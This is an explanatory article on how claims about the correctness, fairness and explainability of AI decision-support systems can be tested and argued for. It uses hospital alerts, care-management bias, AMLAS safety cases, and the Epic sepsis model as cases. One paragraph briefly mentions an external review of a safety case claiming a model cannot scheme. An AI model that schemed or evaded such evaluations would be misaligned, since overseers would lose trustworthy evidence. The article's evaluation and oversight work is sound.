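# Assurance and explanation claims for AI decision-support systems: what they can establish about correctness and fairness

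## What decision-support systems claim, and the terms used to judge the claims

An AI decision-support system is software that gives a person a score, classification or recommendation to use in making a decision. Hospitals use such systems to identify patients at risk, welfare agencies to choose which claims to investigate, and banks to assess loan applications. Their makers and users claim that the outputs are correct, that the system treats groups fairly, or that anyone can see the reasons behind a result. Much of the difficulty in judging these systems arises because people often offer evidence for one of these claims as if it supported another.

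Take an invented hospital alert. It reads the vital signs and laboratory results of patients on ordinary wards and flags those likely to deteriorate, meaning to die or to need intensive care. One night it flags a woman recovering from surgery, and a line beside the flag names her rising breathing rate as the main factor. Someone could make four claims about what has just happened:

- **Correctness:** this woman really is about to deteriorate.
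- **Reliability:** over many patients, under the conditions in which the hospital uses it, the alert performs as well as it should.
- **Fairness:** the alert's results do not put some group of patients at an unjustified disadvantage.
- **Explanation:** the line about her breathing gives a true account of why the alert flagged her.

Any of these can hold while the other three fail. A fault might make the alert flag everyone on a ward that serves the city's poorest district and print "breathing rate" beside every flag. If the woman does deteriorate, her flag was correct, but the alert is unreliable, its false alarms fall heavily on one group, and the printed reason is false. The alert might instead perform well over thousands of patients, even though it is wrong about her, most of the patients it misses belong to one ethnic minority, and nobody can say why it flagged her. A lottery would flag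 every group at the same rate, which is fair by at least one measure, but it would be useless for finding sick people. A rule that flags everyone over 80 and nobody else needs no further explanation, but it is wrong about a healthy 85-year-old, it misses every younger patient who deteriorates, and all its false alarms fall on the old.

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the risk guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), also says that a transparent system need not be accurate or fair. It adds that accuracy and fairness are hard to establish in an opaque system, which probably accounts for much of the confusion between transparency and these other properties. Being able to look inside a system helps a person search for faults but does not show whether they will find any.

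### Decision support and its main forms

One real counterpart to the invented alert is eCART, a product of the US company AgileMD that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared for sale in June 2024. It scores adult ward patients from 0 to 100, with default thresholds of 93 for moderate risk and 97 for high risk. In its summary for the FDA, reproduced by the medical-software consultancy Innolitics, AgileMD tells staff not to base treatment decisions on the score alone. The product's public registry entry, CHAI's *eCARTv5 Clinical Deterioration Suite*, describes "full human oversight" and no automation of clinical decisions.

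An automated system acts on its own output, as when a lender's software turns down an application that no employee reads. The same model can support decisions or automate them, depending on how people use it. If nurses call the emergency team at every alert without looking at the patient, the system is in effect automated, even if it is labelled decision support. AgileMD's accuracy figures describe the scores, but what happens to a patient also depends on how staff respond to them. NIST therefore wants measures of accuracy to take account of people and AI working together.

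What "correct" means depends on the form of the output. A **risk score** assigns a number to a case. A single score is hard to call right or wrong, because most patients with a 10% risk stay well and the score may still be good. It can only be tested over many cases. A **classifier** puts each case into a category. Adding a cut-off to a risk score makes it a classifier, and the invented alert works this way. A **ranked recommendation** orders the options, such as which benefit claims an investigator should open first. The ranking may be sound at the top but poor further down, where nobody checks it.

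**Advice written by a language model**, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text, is the least structured form of output. An answer to a doctor's question may contain a diagnosis, a drug and a dose, and any of these can be wrong on its own. The answer may also give reasons. Whether they make medical sense is a separate question from whether they describe how the model reached its answer.

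### The alert in figures

Suppose the hospital tests its alert on the records of 10,000 past admissions, counting each admission once. To score the alert, it needs a **reference answer**, the label or outcome against which an output counts as right or wrong. Here, the reference answer is whether the record shows a death or a move to intensive care. By this standard, patients deteriorated in 800 admissions. The alert flags 1,200 admissions, 600 of them correctly. It therefore raises 600 false alarms, misses 200 deteriorations, and correctly leaves 8,600 admissions unflagged.

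| | Deteriorated | Did not deteriorate | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 600 | 600 | 1,200 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 8,600 | 8,800 |
| Total | 800 | 9,200 | 10,000 |

Three rates come out of the four inner cells, and they differ in what they divide by.

- **Sensitivity** is the share of true cases that the system flags: 600 / 800 = 75%.
- **Positive predictive value** is the share of flagged cases that are true cases: 600 / 1,200 = 50%.
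- **False positive rate** is the share of non-cases that the system flags: 600 / 9,200 = 6.5%.

Sensitivity matters to a patient who is about to collapse. The nurse who answers the flags is also affected by the positive predictive value, which here means that half of the flags are false alarms. The overall share of right answers is less useful than it sounds, because an alert that never flagged anyone would do equally well. The actual alert is right about 600 + 8,600 = 9,200 patients, or 92%. An alert that never flagged anyone would be right about the 9,200 patients who stayed well, which is also 92%.

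These figures are optimistic. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six real scores on 362,926 hospital stays, 4.6% of which included a deterioration. When the moderate-risk cut-offs were chosen to give the scores similar sensitivity, their positive predictive values ranged from 6.3% to 17.3%. In AgileMD's larger set of past records, as reproduced by Innolitics, eCART's moderate-risk cut-off had a sensitivity of 51.8% and a positive predictive value of 9.0%. Its false positive rate was 6.9%, almost the same as the invented alert's.

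The system in the invented example is right half the time it flags and AgileMD's is right one time in eleven, although the two raise false alarms at nearly the same rate. Most of this gap arises because AgileMD counted individual scores, about 75 per hospital stay, and treated a score as a true case only if the patient died or moved to intensive care within the next 24 hours. Only 1.3% of scores were true cases, compared with 8% of admissions in the invented example.

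If the invented alert did the same job with its sensitivity and false positive rate unchanged, there would now be 130 true cases among 10,000 scores. It would flag about 98 of them, along with about 644 of the 9,870 non-cases. Its positive predictive value would fall from 50% to 13%, although it would distinguish cases from non-cases exactly as well as before. Readers can learn very little from a positive predictive value quoted without the rate of true cases and the unit of counting.

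### Assurance, verification and validation

**Assurance** is justified confidence that a system has a stated property in a stated use. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Jia, McDermid and colleagues, 2021) uses the word in much this way, and NIST's glossary entry for *security assurance* emphasizes the grounds for the confidence. The hospital has assurance about its alert's 75% sensitivity if it knows how the testers got the figure and has reason to think that next winter's patients will resemble those in the records. Staff who trust the alert only because they have grown fond of it have confidence but no assurance. An assurance case is a written account of the argument for the confidence and the evidence supporting it.

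**Verification** means showing that a system meets its specified requirements. If the hospital's contract requires a sensitivity of at least 70% on past admissions, the test above verifies that the alert complies. **Validation** means showing that the system meets the needs of its intended use. The same alert could still fail validation, for instance by flagging patients too late for anyone to act. At the high-risk cut-off, Edelson and colleagues found a median warning time of 11 hours for eCART and one hour for the Epic Deterioration Index, a widely available competitor, counting each missed patient as zero hours.

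Jia and colleagues describe verification as building the system right and validation as building the right system. They note that with machine learning, where a program derives its rule from examples, there is often no clear specification to verify against. Developers then tend to aim at beating human performance, but clinicians differ from one another and may disagree about the best treatment. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) notes that validation requires knowledge of the user and the setting, so a vendor cannot complete it from the specification alone.

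The meanings of these terms vary in practice. The US regulation for eCART's class of device calls for "validation using an independent data set", which means testing on fresh records, a much narrower task than showing that the system serves its purpose. CHAI's registry entry describes eCART as validated across "all age, sex and race", apparently in this narrower sense. Such a phrase can cover differences in performance between groups. In AgileMD's results by race, sensitivity at the moderate-risk cut-off ranged from 46.6% among American Indian or Alaska Native patients to 56.5% among Native Hawaiian or other Pacific Islander patients. All five groups met the company's performance thresholds, which is a claim that performance was adequate within each group, not that it was equal between them. The vocabulary is still unsettled. In *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026),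 a draft published in August, NIST invited comment on the definitions of testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

### Explanation, justification and faithfulness

An **explanation** is an account of how or why a system produced an output, such as "the alert flagged her because her breathing rate rose from 16 to 26 a minute." A **justification** gives reasons why a decision is right by some outside standard, such as "a patient breathing at that rate after surgery needs a doctor's review under the hospital's protocol." The two may cite the same fact, but a justification does not depend on how the system produced its output, or on whether a system was used at all.

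*Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two questions from lending. "Why did the system deny me credit?" is about what happened inside the system, whereas "Why am I not credit-worthy?" is about the applicant's finances. A model may predict well from stand-ins for the real causes, so a true answer to the first question can leave the applicant knowing no more about their finances.

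**Faithfulness** is how accurately an explanation describes what the system did. Martens and colleagues give the example of an unfaithful explanation that cites "employment stability" when the credit model does not use it. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) calls this property explanation accuracy and distinguishes it from decision accuracy, which is whether the output was right. The hospital alert shows why the distinction is needed. If a loose sensor records 60 breaths a minute and the alert therefore flags a healthy patient, "breathing rate" is a faithful explanation of a wrong output. It is still useful because it leads the nurse to check the sensor. If the alert correctly flags a sick patient mainly because a worried doctor had ordered an unusual blood test, "breathing rate" is an unfaithful explanation of a correct output,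 but it will look convincing because the patient is in fact breathing fast.

The risk that an explanation is unfaithful depends on where it comes from. An **interpretable model**, such as a short decision tree or a table of points, is simple enough for a person to read its rule directly, so Phillips and colleagues say the model itself is the explanation. Jia and colleagues note, however, that even a simple type of model becomes hard to follow once it has more inputs than a person can keep in mind. A **post hoc explanation** comes from a separate method applied to a model that nobody can read directly, sometimes only by feeding it inputs and observing the outputs. Because the method is separate from the model, it can misdescribe how the model makes its predictions.

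Researchers disagree about whether readable models are less accurate. Phillips and colleagues cite several sources that assert a trade-off, but also cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that in many cases there is none. The comparison by Edelson and colleagues partly supports both sides. The National Early Warning Score, a points system that staff can add up without a computer, did better than Epic's AI index but worse than eCART. eCART uses gradient boosting, a technique that combines many small models into one that is hard to read.

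Explanations also differ in how much they cover. A **local** explanation covers one output, such as the line beside the woman's flag, and a **global** explanation covers the model as a whole. A points table provides both, since the table is the global account and one patient's sum is the local one. For an opaque alert, an analyst might train a small decision tree to imitate the alert across all patients, and use a different method to list the factors behind a single flag. The tree may match the alert well on average but still be wrong about this woman. Even if the list is right about her, it may not show that the alert treats other patients with the same breathing rate quite differently.

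## Turning a claim into something that can be tested and argued for

The hospital cannot test a vendor's claim that its alert is "accurate and fair" if the claim doesn't specify which patients the alert is accurate for, what it is compared with, or how accurate is enough. Before it sees any results, the hospital should make ten choices that turn the phrase into a claim that evidence could contradict.

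It can start with the user, the population and the decision. Here the user is the nurse in charge of a ward, the population is adults on the hospital's own medical and surgical wards, and the decision is whether to ask a doctor to see the patient within 30 minutes. The reference answer is still a death or a move to intensive care, as in the first test. The decision affects what counts as a success, because a late flag doesn't help the doctor. The hospital therefore counts only flags that come at least two hours before either event.

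The comparator is whatever the ward would use without the alert. The ward's nurses already calculate the National Early Warning Score. Suppose this score, set to raise the same 1,200 flags, would have caught 560 of the 800 deteriorations. The alert caught 600, so it would find 40 more patients than the ward finds now.

The next step is to weigh the harm each error does. A missed deterioration can lead to a patient's death, while a false alarm takes up a doctor's time, and enough false alarms make nurses less attentive. Suppose a lower cut-off would catch another 40 patients and add 600 false alarms, or 15 for each extra patient. A hospital that considers one miss as bad as 20 false alarms should lower the cut-off, but one that considers it only as bad as 10 should not. Clinicians and managers have to choose this number, because no test can supply it.

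Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, suggest three sources for the acceptance threshold: the performance of an existing system, existing safety standards, and the views of people who know the setting. In cancer screening, they would base the acceptable error rates on how well human experts perform and how much checking follows. The hospital also needs a threshold for fairness, and it chooses one of several possible measures by limiting how far sensitivity may fall in any ethnic group.

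The maker of an AI system could report almost any accuracy by excluding enough hard cases. Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, interviewed a maker of breast-screening software that does not process images it cannot read. That is sensible, but a claim about such a tool should report how many images it leaves out.

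The last two choices are the system version and the events that end the claim's validity. A version includes the cut-off and the equipment that feeds the model. Hawkins and colleagues note that a screening system may perform differently with different X-ray machines, so its description must list the permitted ones. With all ten choices made, the claim for the alert reads:

> Version 2.3 of the alert, at its default cut-off and with the current bedside monitors, helps the nurse in charge of a medical or surgical ward at this hospital decide whether a doctor should see an adult patient within 30 minutes. It flags at least 70% of admissions in which the patient dies or moves to intensive care, and does so at least two hours before the event. At least 40% of its flags are correct. It catches more of these patients than the National Early Warning Score does with the same number of flags. Its sensitivity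 in each ethnic group that the hospital records is at most five percentage points below the overall figure. The hospital chose the cut-off on the view that one missed patient is as bad as 10 false alarms. The claim excludes patients receiving end-of-life care and those without a full set of vital signs, and the hospital publishes the number of each. The claim lapses after one year, or sooner if the hospital changes the software, the cut-off, the monitors or its rules for admission to intensive care, or if sensitivity over any three months falls below 70%.

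The hospital would have to run the first test again because it counted a flag as correct however late it came and did not break the results down by ethnic group. The test found a sensitivity of 75% and a positive predictive value of 50%, which would otherwise look like a comfortable pass.

### When the reference answer is wrong

The reference answer is the most likely of the ten choices to undermine the others. Testers compute sensitivity, false alarms and differences between groups by comparing the model's outputs with the reference answer, so a model that reproduces errors in that answer will score well on all three.

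The best-known case involves software that US health systems use to choose patients for "care management", which offers extra nursing and appointments to people with complex illnesses. By industry estimates, such tools assess about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The tool did not use race as an input. Patients whose risk scores were above the 97th percentile qualified for the programme automatically.

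The developers wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs but trained the tool to predict the next year's medical costs. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Anyone who checked the scores against spending would have found little sign of bias.

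Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the scores with the patients' health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. This gap arises because the health system spends an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understates Black patients' need. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The Black share of those who qualified automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

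To isolate the effect of the label, the researchers trained three new models the same way on the same kind of data, changing only what each one predicted. The table describes the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

| What the model predicts | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
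| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own target, and none does badly on the others. A developer looking only at predictive performance would have seen modest differences between the models, but the choice of target nearly doubles the proportion of Black patients in the group.

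The tool's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Replacing the cost label with an index combining cost and health cut the excess to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. Some of that improvement was predictable, because the new label included a health measure and the test was also about health. Neither label measures who would benefit most from the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems assume the neediest patients would benefit most.

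Human review did little to correct the error. Doctors helped decide who enrolled, and 19.2% of the enrolled patients were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if patients with similar scores had been selected at random.

A developer can look for this problem before building anything. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* includes the question of whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) describes a way to compare candidate labels on a small sample and applies it to 1,024 patients from a version of the same health-spending problem.

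The hospital alert has a similar weakness. A move to intensive care depends on how sick the patient is, whether a bed is free and whether a doctor asks for one. If doctors refer equally sick patients from one ward less often, the records will show fewer deteriorations there, and a model trained on them will give those patients lower scores. Those low scores will look correct when tested against the same records. In a real example from Hawkins and colleagues, predictions of death among Covid-19 patients in intensive care are highly sensitive to admission criteria, which vary between hospitals and with demand. The hospital could check for this problem by asking doctors to review a sample of unflagged patients' notes and judge, without seeing the alert's scores, which patients had needed urgent care.

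### Setting out the argument

Even a good test result supports a claim only through a chain of reasoning, which an assurance case puts in writing. Many industries draw this reasoning in Goal Structuring Notation, a standard set of diagram symbols summarized in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). A claim appears as a "goal", and a "strategy" explains how the writer splits a goal into smaller ones. The writer keeps splitting until a piece of evidence, called a "solution", can support each goal directly. Notes on context and assumptions state the conditions under which a goal holds. A mark identifies undeveloped goals, which the writer has not yet worked out how to support.

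Written as a list, part of the case for the alert might look like this:

- **Goal 1:** The alert meets the full claim.
  - *Context:* version 2.3, on this hospital's medical and surgical wards.
  - *Assumption:* next year's patients will resemble those in the records.
  - *Strategy:* argue separately about missed patients, false alarms, ethnic groups and the nurses' response.
    - **Goal 2:** It flags at least 70% of deteriorations two hours ahead. *Solution:* the repeated test on past admissions.
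    - **Goal 3:** At least 40% of its flags are correct. *Solution:* the same test.
    - **Goal 4:** Sensitivity is close to the overall figure in every ethnic group. *Undeveloped.*
    - **Goal 5:** Nurses make better decisions about calling a doctor when they have the alert. *Undeveloped.*

A reader can see at once that the hospital has evidence about the scores but none yet about ethnic groups or nurses. These gaps would be easy to miss in a long report full of accuracy figures.

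The writer of a case should also look for **defeaters**, which are reasons to doubt a step in it. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a log showing that the alert caught only half of last month's deteriorations. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as the discovery that some of the test admissions were in the training data. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the conclusion does not follow from the evidence, even if the evidence is sound. For example, the test might have covered only the summer, while the claim covers the whole year.

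Under the approach in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a case is incomplete until its authors have dismissed each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes that authors record their reasons for each dismissal so that a reviewer can check them.

### The six stages of AMLAS

Goal Structuring Notation provides a format for the argument but does not specify what evidence to collect. AMLAS, a method Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, links the argument to the ordinary steps of building a machine-learning component. At each stage, the team also fills in a template for that part of the argument, and the six parts together make up the component's safety case.

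| Stage | What the team produces | For the hospital alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component, in plain terms | Warn the nurse early enough for a doctor to help |
| 2. Requirements | The same requirements in terms that a model can meet, with a check that nothing got lost | Sensitivity of at least 70%, two hours ahead |
| 3. Data management | Requirements for the data, separate sets for development, internal testing and verification, and checks on them | Records from every ward and season |
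| 4. Model learning | The model and its internal test results | Version 2.3 |
| 5. Verification | Results on data that the model has not met before | The test on past admissions |
| 6. Deployment | The component inside the wider system, with results of tests on the whole | Flags that reach the nurse's screen despite real delays and faulty sensors |

The stages form a loop. If verification shows that the alert misses patients with kidney disease, the team may need to collect more records or rewrite the requirement.

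AMLAS covers only the component. It takes the safety requirements of the whole system as given, and the scoping argument states the assumption that they are correct. If the hospital has overlooked a danger, such as nurses checking unflagged patients less often, a team could complete all six stages without noticing. The method also focuses on models trained on labelled examples before use. Paterson and colleagues say their work mainly concerns such traditional components rather than large language models, so a hospital would need to go well beyond it to assure a chatbot's written advice.

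Developers do not necessarily work this way. Laher and colleagues held workshops with two health AI companies, the breast-screening firm and another whose software identifies people at risk of emergency hospital care. Both judged safety mostly by performance figures such as sensitivity and did not trace those figures to specific dangers in the wider system. The screening firm argued that a more accurate model is safer, but this is true only if the remaining errors are no more harmful than the ones the firm removed. The sample is small, but both companies were deploying their products or ready to do so.

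### The AI Clinician for sepsis

*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) applied AMLAS to the AI Clinician, a research system for intensive-care patients with sepsis, a severe infection that causes organs to fail. The system recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Its developers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a program searches for the decisions that earn the highest total reward. The reward depended on whether the patient was alive after 90 days.

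Experts disagree about the best treatment for sepsis, so the team could not specify a correct dose for every patient. Instead, clinicians on the team defined four decisions that looked plainly dangerous. The table uses mean arterial pressure (average blood pressure) and central venous pressure (a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation), in millimetres of mercury.

| Patient's state | Hazardous decision | How often clinicians had made it |
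|---|---|---:|
| Arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 15,630 of 29,089 (54%) |
| Arterial pressure above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose | 2,986 of 118,869 (3%) |
| Arterial pressure of 55 or less and venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 356 of 661 (54%) |
| Arterial pressure of 75 or more, venous pressure of 15 or more, and over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Maximum fluid dose | 3,517 of 9,409 (37%) |

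The team then compared the AI Clinician's recommendations with what doctors had done at 984,269 points in old patient records. The doctors had made one of the four decisions 21,489 times, and the AI Clinician recommended one of them 20,079 times. The AI Clinician did better in three of the scenarios, but the difference was not statistically significant for patients with low pressure on both measures.

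Next, the team retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, a value chosen by trial and error. The number of hazardous decisions fell to 18,929, 12% below the doctors' total. The estimated value of the system's decisions fell from 99.5 to 90 reward points, compared with about zero for the doctors. Festor and colleagues conclude that it is possible to improve safety without giving up much performance.

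The support for that conclusion is weak. No patient received the recommended doses, and the value figures are estimates of what would have happened, based on records of doctors' decisions. The overall counts come from the training data, so they show that the penalty changed the model's recommendations but give little evidence of what it would recommend for new patients. The retrained system still recommended thousands of doses that its designers had described as "obviously" dangerous. The results support the claim that the system made fewer hazardous recommendations than doctors in these records, but not the claim that it avoids hazardous recommendations.

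The reference answer is questionable here too, because doctors left very low blood pressure largely untreated in more than half of the cases, which suggests that some of them had a reason. Festor and colleagues found that these patients tended to be less ill in other ways, and they accept that some were probably at the end of life despite efforts to exclude them. Some patients with bleeding around the brain need high blood pressure, so a large vasopressor dose may be right for them. The researchers acknowledge these problems and that they left out parts of AMLAS, including tests in a working hospital. They call the method necessary but not sufficient, and the original system a proof of concept that nobody should use as it is.

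### Confirmation bias and the reply to it

People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson is the most prominent critic of safety cases on this ground. Her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) examined the growing role of safety cases in approving dangerous systems, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) lists confirmation bias among the main problems she identifies. According to research cited in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015), it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias.

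The standard example of a misleading safety case is that of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave described the safety case as "riddled with errors" and essentially a paperwork exercise that missed the key dangers. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* treats the accident as a warning about organizations that write elaborate safety arguments instead of making things safe. The accident shows that a bad safety case can give false comfort, but not how often this happens or whether another form of approval would have caught the faults.

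Supporters accept part of the objection. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), two of whom helped to develop AMLAS, reject some criticisms, such as the idea that developers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. The fullest reply is in *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which requires a documented search for defeaters. It also describes the countercase, an assurance case for the opposite conclusion. For the hospital alert, a countercase would be the best available argument that the alert misses more than 30% of deteriorating patients.

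Developers can still raise superficial defeaters that serve only to inflate confidence, as *Defeater Cards* warns, and people who want a system approved are badly placed to think of serious ones. Outsiders have less reason to hold back. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes reviewers who tried to show that a Google DeepMind model was unsafe to deploy. They found that the safety case's main claim was under-specified, and that its tests observed behaviour in particular tasks, whereas the claim was that the model lacked certain dangerous capabilities altogether. *Assurance 2.0* agrees that competent outside reviewers are a good defence but notes that they usually arrive late, when changes are expensive.

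### Who reviews the argument

The vendor, the hospital or an outside firm could review the case for the alert. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wants outside firms to do more of this work. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 520 companies in the UK's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024, but independent reviewers make up a relatively small part of it.

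A hospital would have trouble telling a good reviewer from a bad one. *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025), from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, reports that it is still unclear what good AI assurance looks like and that the government is considering certification. Reviewers also need access to data, test results and the model itself, but the law firm Burges Salmon notes in *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap* that companies without clear guidance may prefer to withhold such information. A reviewer who saw only the vendor's summary could not discover that some test patients were also in the training data.

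In June 2026, as the next step in the roadmap, DSIT convened a consortium under BCS, the professional body for computing. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* (2026), the members include the national bodies for standards, accreditation and measurement, and the initial term is one year. The consortium is to write a voluntary code of ethics, set out the skills reviewers need, and map the information each kind of review requires. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* (2026) adds that a register of practitioners is a likely way to show who follows the code. The trade association techUK, which leads the consortium's industry group, reported in *One year on* (2026) that all three tasks were still under way a year after the roadmap appeared. For now, a hospital that hires an outside reviewer has to judge the reviewer's competence for itself,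 and it would do well to write access to the test records into its contract with the vendor.

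## Testing whether outputs are correct and stable

The hospital's claim about its alert now includes figures that tests can show to be wrong. Testers usually start with old records, which take few resources to use, and involve staff and patients only later.

| Step | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Accuracy on past records that played no part in training | Whether future patients resemble those records |
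| Test at another site | Whether the accuracy survives different patients and record-keeping | Accuracy at the next site |
| Calibration check | Whether a stated risk of 20% means 20% | Whether the model separates sick patients from well ones |
| Silent running | Accuracy on live data, with its real delays and gaps | What staff would do with the output |
| Trial | Whether patients do better when staff have the system | Whether the benefit lasts, or appears elsewhere |
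| Monitoring | Whether performance changes after launch | What caused the change |

### The held-out test and its margin of error

A model can do well on its training records by fitting chance patterns in them, so developers set some records aside and test the finished model on those. All of a patient's admissions must be in the same set. If one is in the training data and another is in the test data, the model has already been trained on information about that patient, which can inflate its test score. The test also becomes less reliable with repeated use, because a developer who adjusts the cut-off after every look at the held-out results is in effect training on them.

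The invented alert caught 600 of 800 deteriorating patients, a sensitivity of 75%. Another 800 patients from the same population would have given a slightly different figure. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error, √(0.75 × 0.25 / 800), or about 1.5 percentage points. Multiplying it by 1.96 gives a 95% confidence interval of about three points either way, from 72% to 78%. If testers repeated the test many times on new samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true sensitivity.

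The margin of error for sensitivity depends on the 800 true cases, not the 10,000 admissions, because sensitivity is calculated only from patients who become ill. In an ethnic group with only 40 true cases, the margin would be 13 points either way, too wide to check the hospital's five-point limit. The interval also accounts only for chance variation in the sample, so it would be just as narrow if half the reference answers were wrong.

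Claims about rare failures need a different calculation. Suppose another vendor says that its alert misses fewer than 1% of deteriorating patients. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of catching *n* such patients in a row would be 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5% at *n* = 299. A test on 299 true cases with no misses therefore supports the vendor's claim with 95% confidence. When 8% of admissions end in deterioration, finding 299 cases takes about 3,700 admissions. If the alert misses one case, the test needs 473 cases to support the claim with the same confidence.

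The number of outputs that must be checked without finding an error is roughly three divided by the claimed maximum failure rate. To support a claim that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, someone must check about 300,000 outputs and find no errors.

### Pieces Technologies and the 1-in-100,000 claim

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells generative AI that summarizes patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, according to a September 2024 press release from the Texas Attorney General announcing a settlement with the company. A hallucination is a false or misleading statement that the model produces as if it were fact. At least four major Texas hospitals were sending the company patient data in real time.

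The state's investigation found that Pieces' accuracy figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals. In the settlement, the company agreed to disclose its products' accuracy correctly and to make sure hospital staff understand how far to rely on them. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated the rate accurately, so the public has no agreed error rate.

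Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, so it had enough to draw a sample that would have settled the matter. But if a clinician needs five minutes to compare a summary with the patient's record, checking 300,000 summaries takes 25,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. Clinicians also overlook errors. If they notice only half of the severe ones, finding none in 300,000 summaries supports only a rate below 1 in 50,000. A company could have software do the checking, but then it would have to measure how many errors the software misses.

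The advertised rate is also ambiguous without a unit. If the rate is per statement and a summary contains 20 statements, one error per 100,000 statements is one per 5,000 summaries. A hospital given such a figure should ask how many outputs people checked, what they compared them with and which errors they counted as severe.

### Another hospital: the Epic sepsis model

A model that passes a test on held-out data can still fail at another hospital. This happened with a sepsis alert from Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model gave each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes.

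Epic reported an **area under the curve** (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at every cut-off. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen true case has a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case, with ties counting as half. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. Because the AUC covers all cut-offs and does not depend on how common the condition is, a nurse cannot use it to work out how many flags will be false alarms.

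*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospitals, covering 38,455 stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%). The AUC was 0.63. At a cut-off of 6, the alert fired in 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 sepsis cases (67%). Only 12% of the stays it flagged involved sepsis. It picked up just 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time, the group an alert could have helped most.

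Epic's calculation was correct under its own definitions. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after treatment began. A model can do well on Epic's test by picking up signs that a doctor already suspects sepsis. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary published in October 2026, concludes that the model had learned to detect clinicians' suspicion rather than physiological signs of sepsis. It reports that the model's headline figure of 87% fell to 53% on data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

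In 2022, Epic released a second version, which each health system can train on its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. To make the sites comparable, they chose the cut-off for each site that caught 60% of its sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
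|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Cut-off that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis, in hours | 7.3 | 10.3 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
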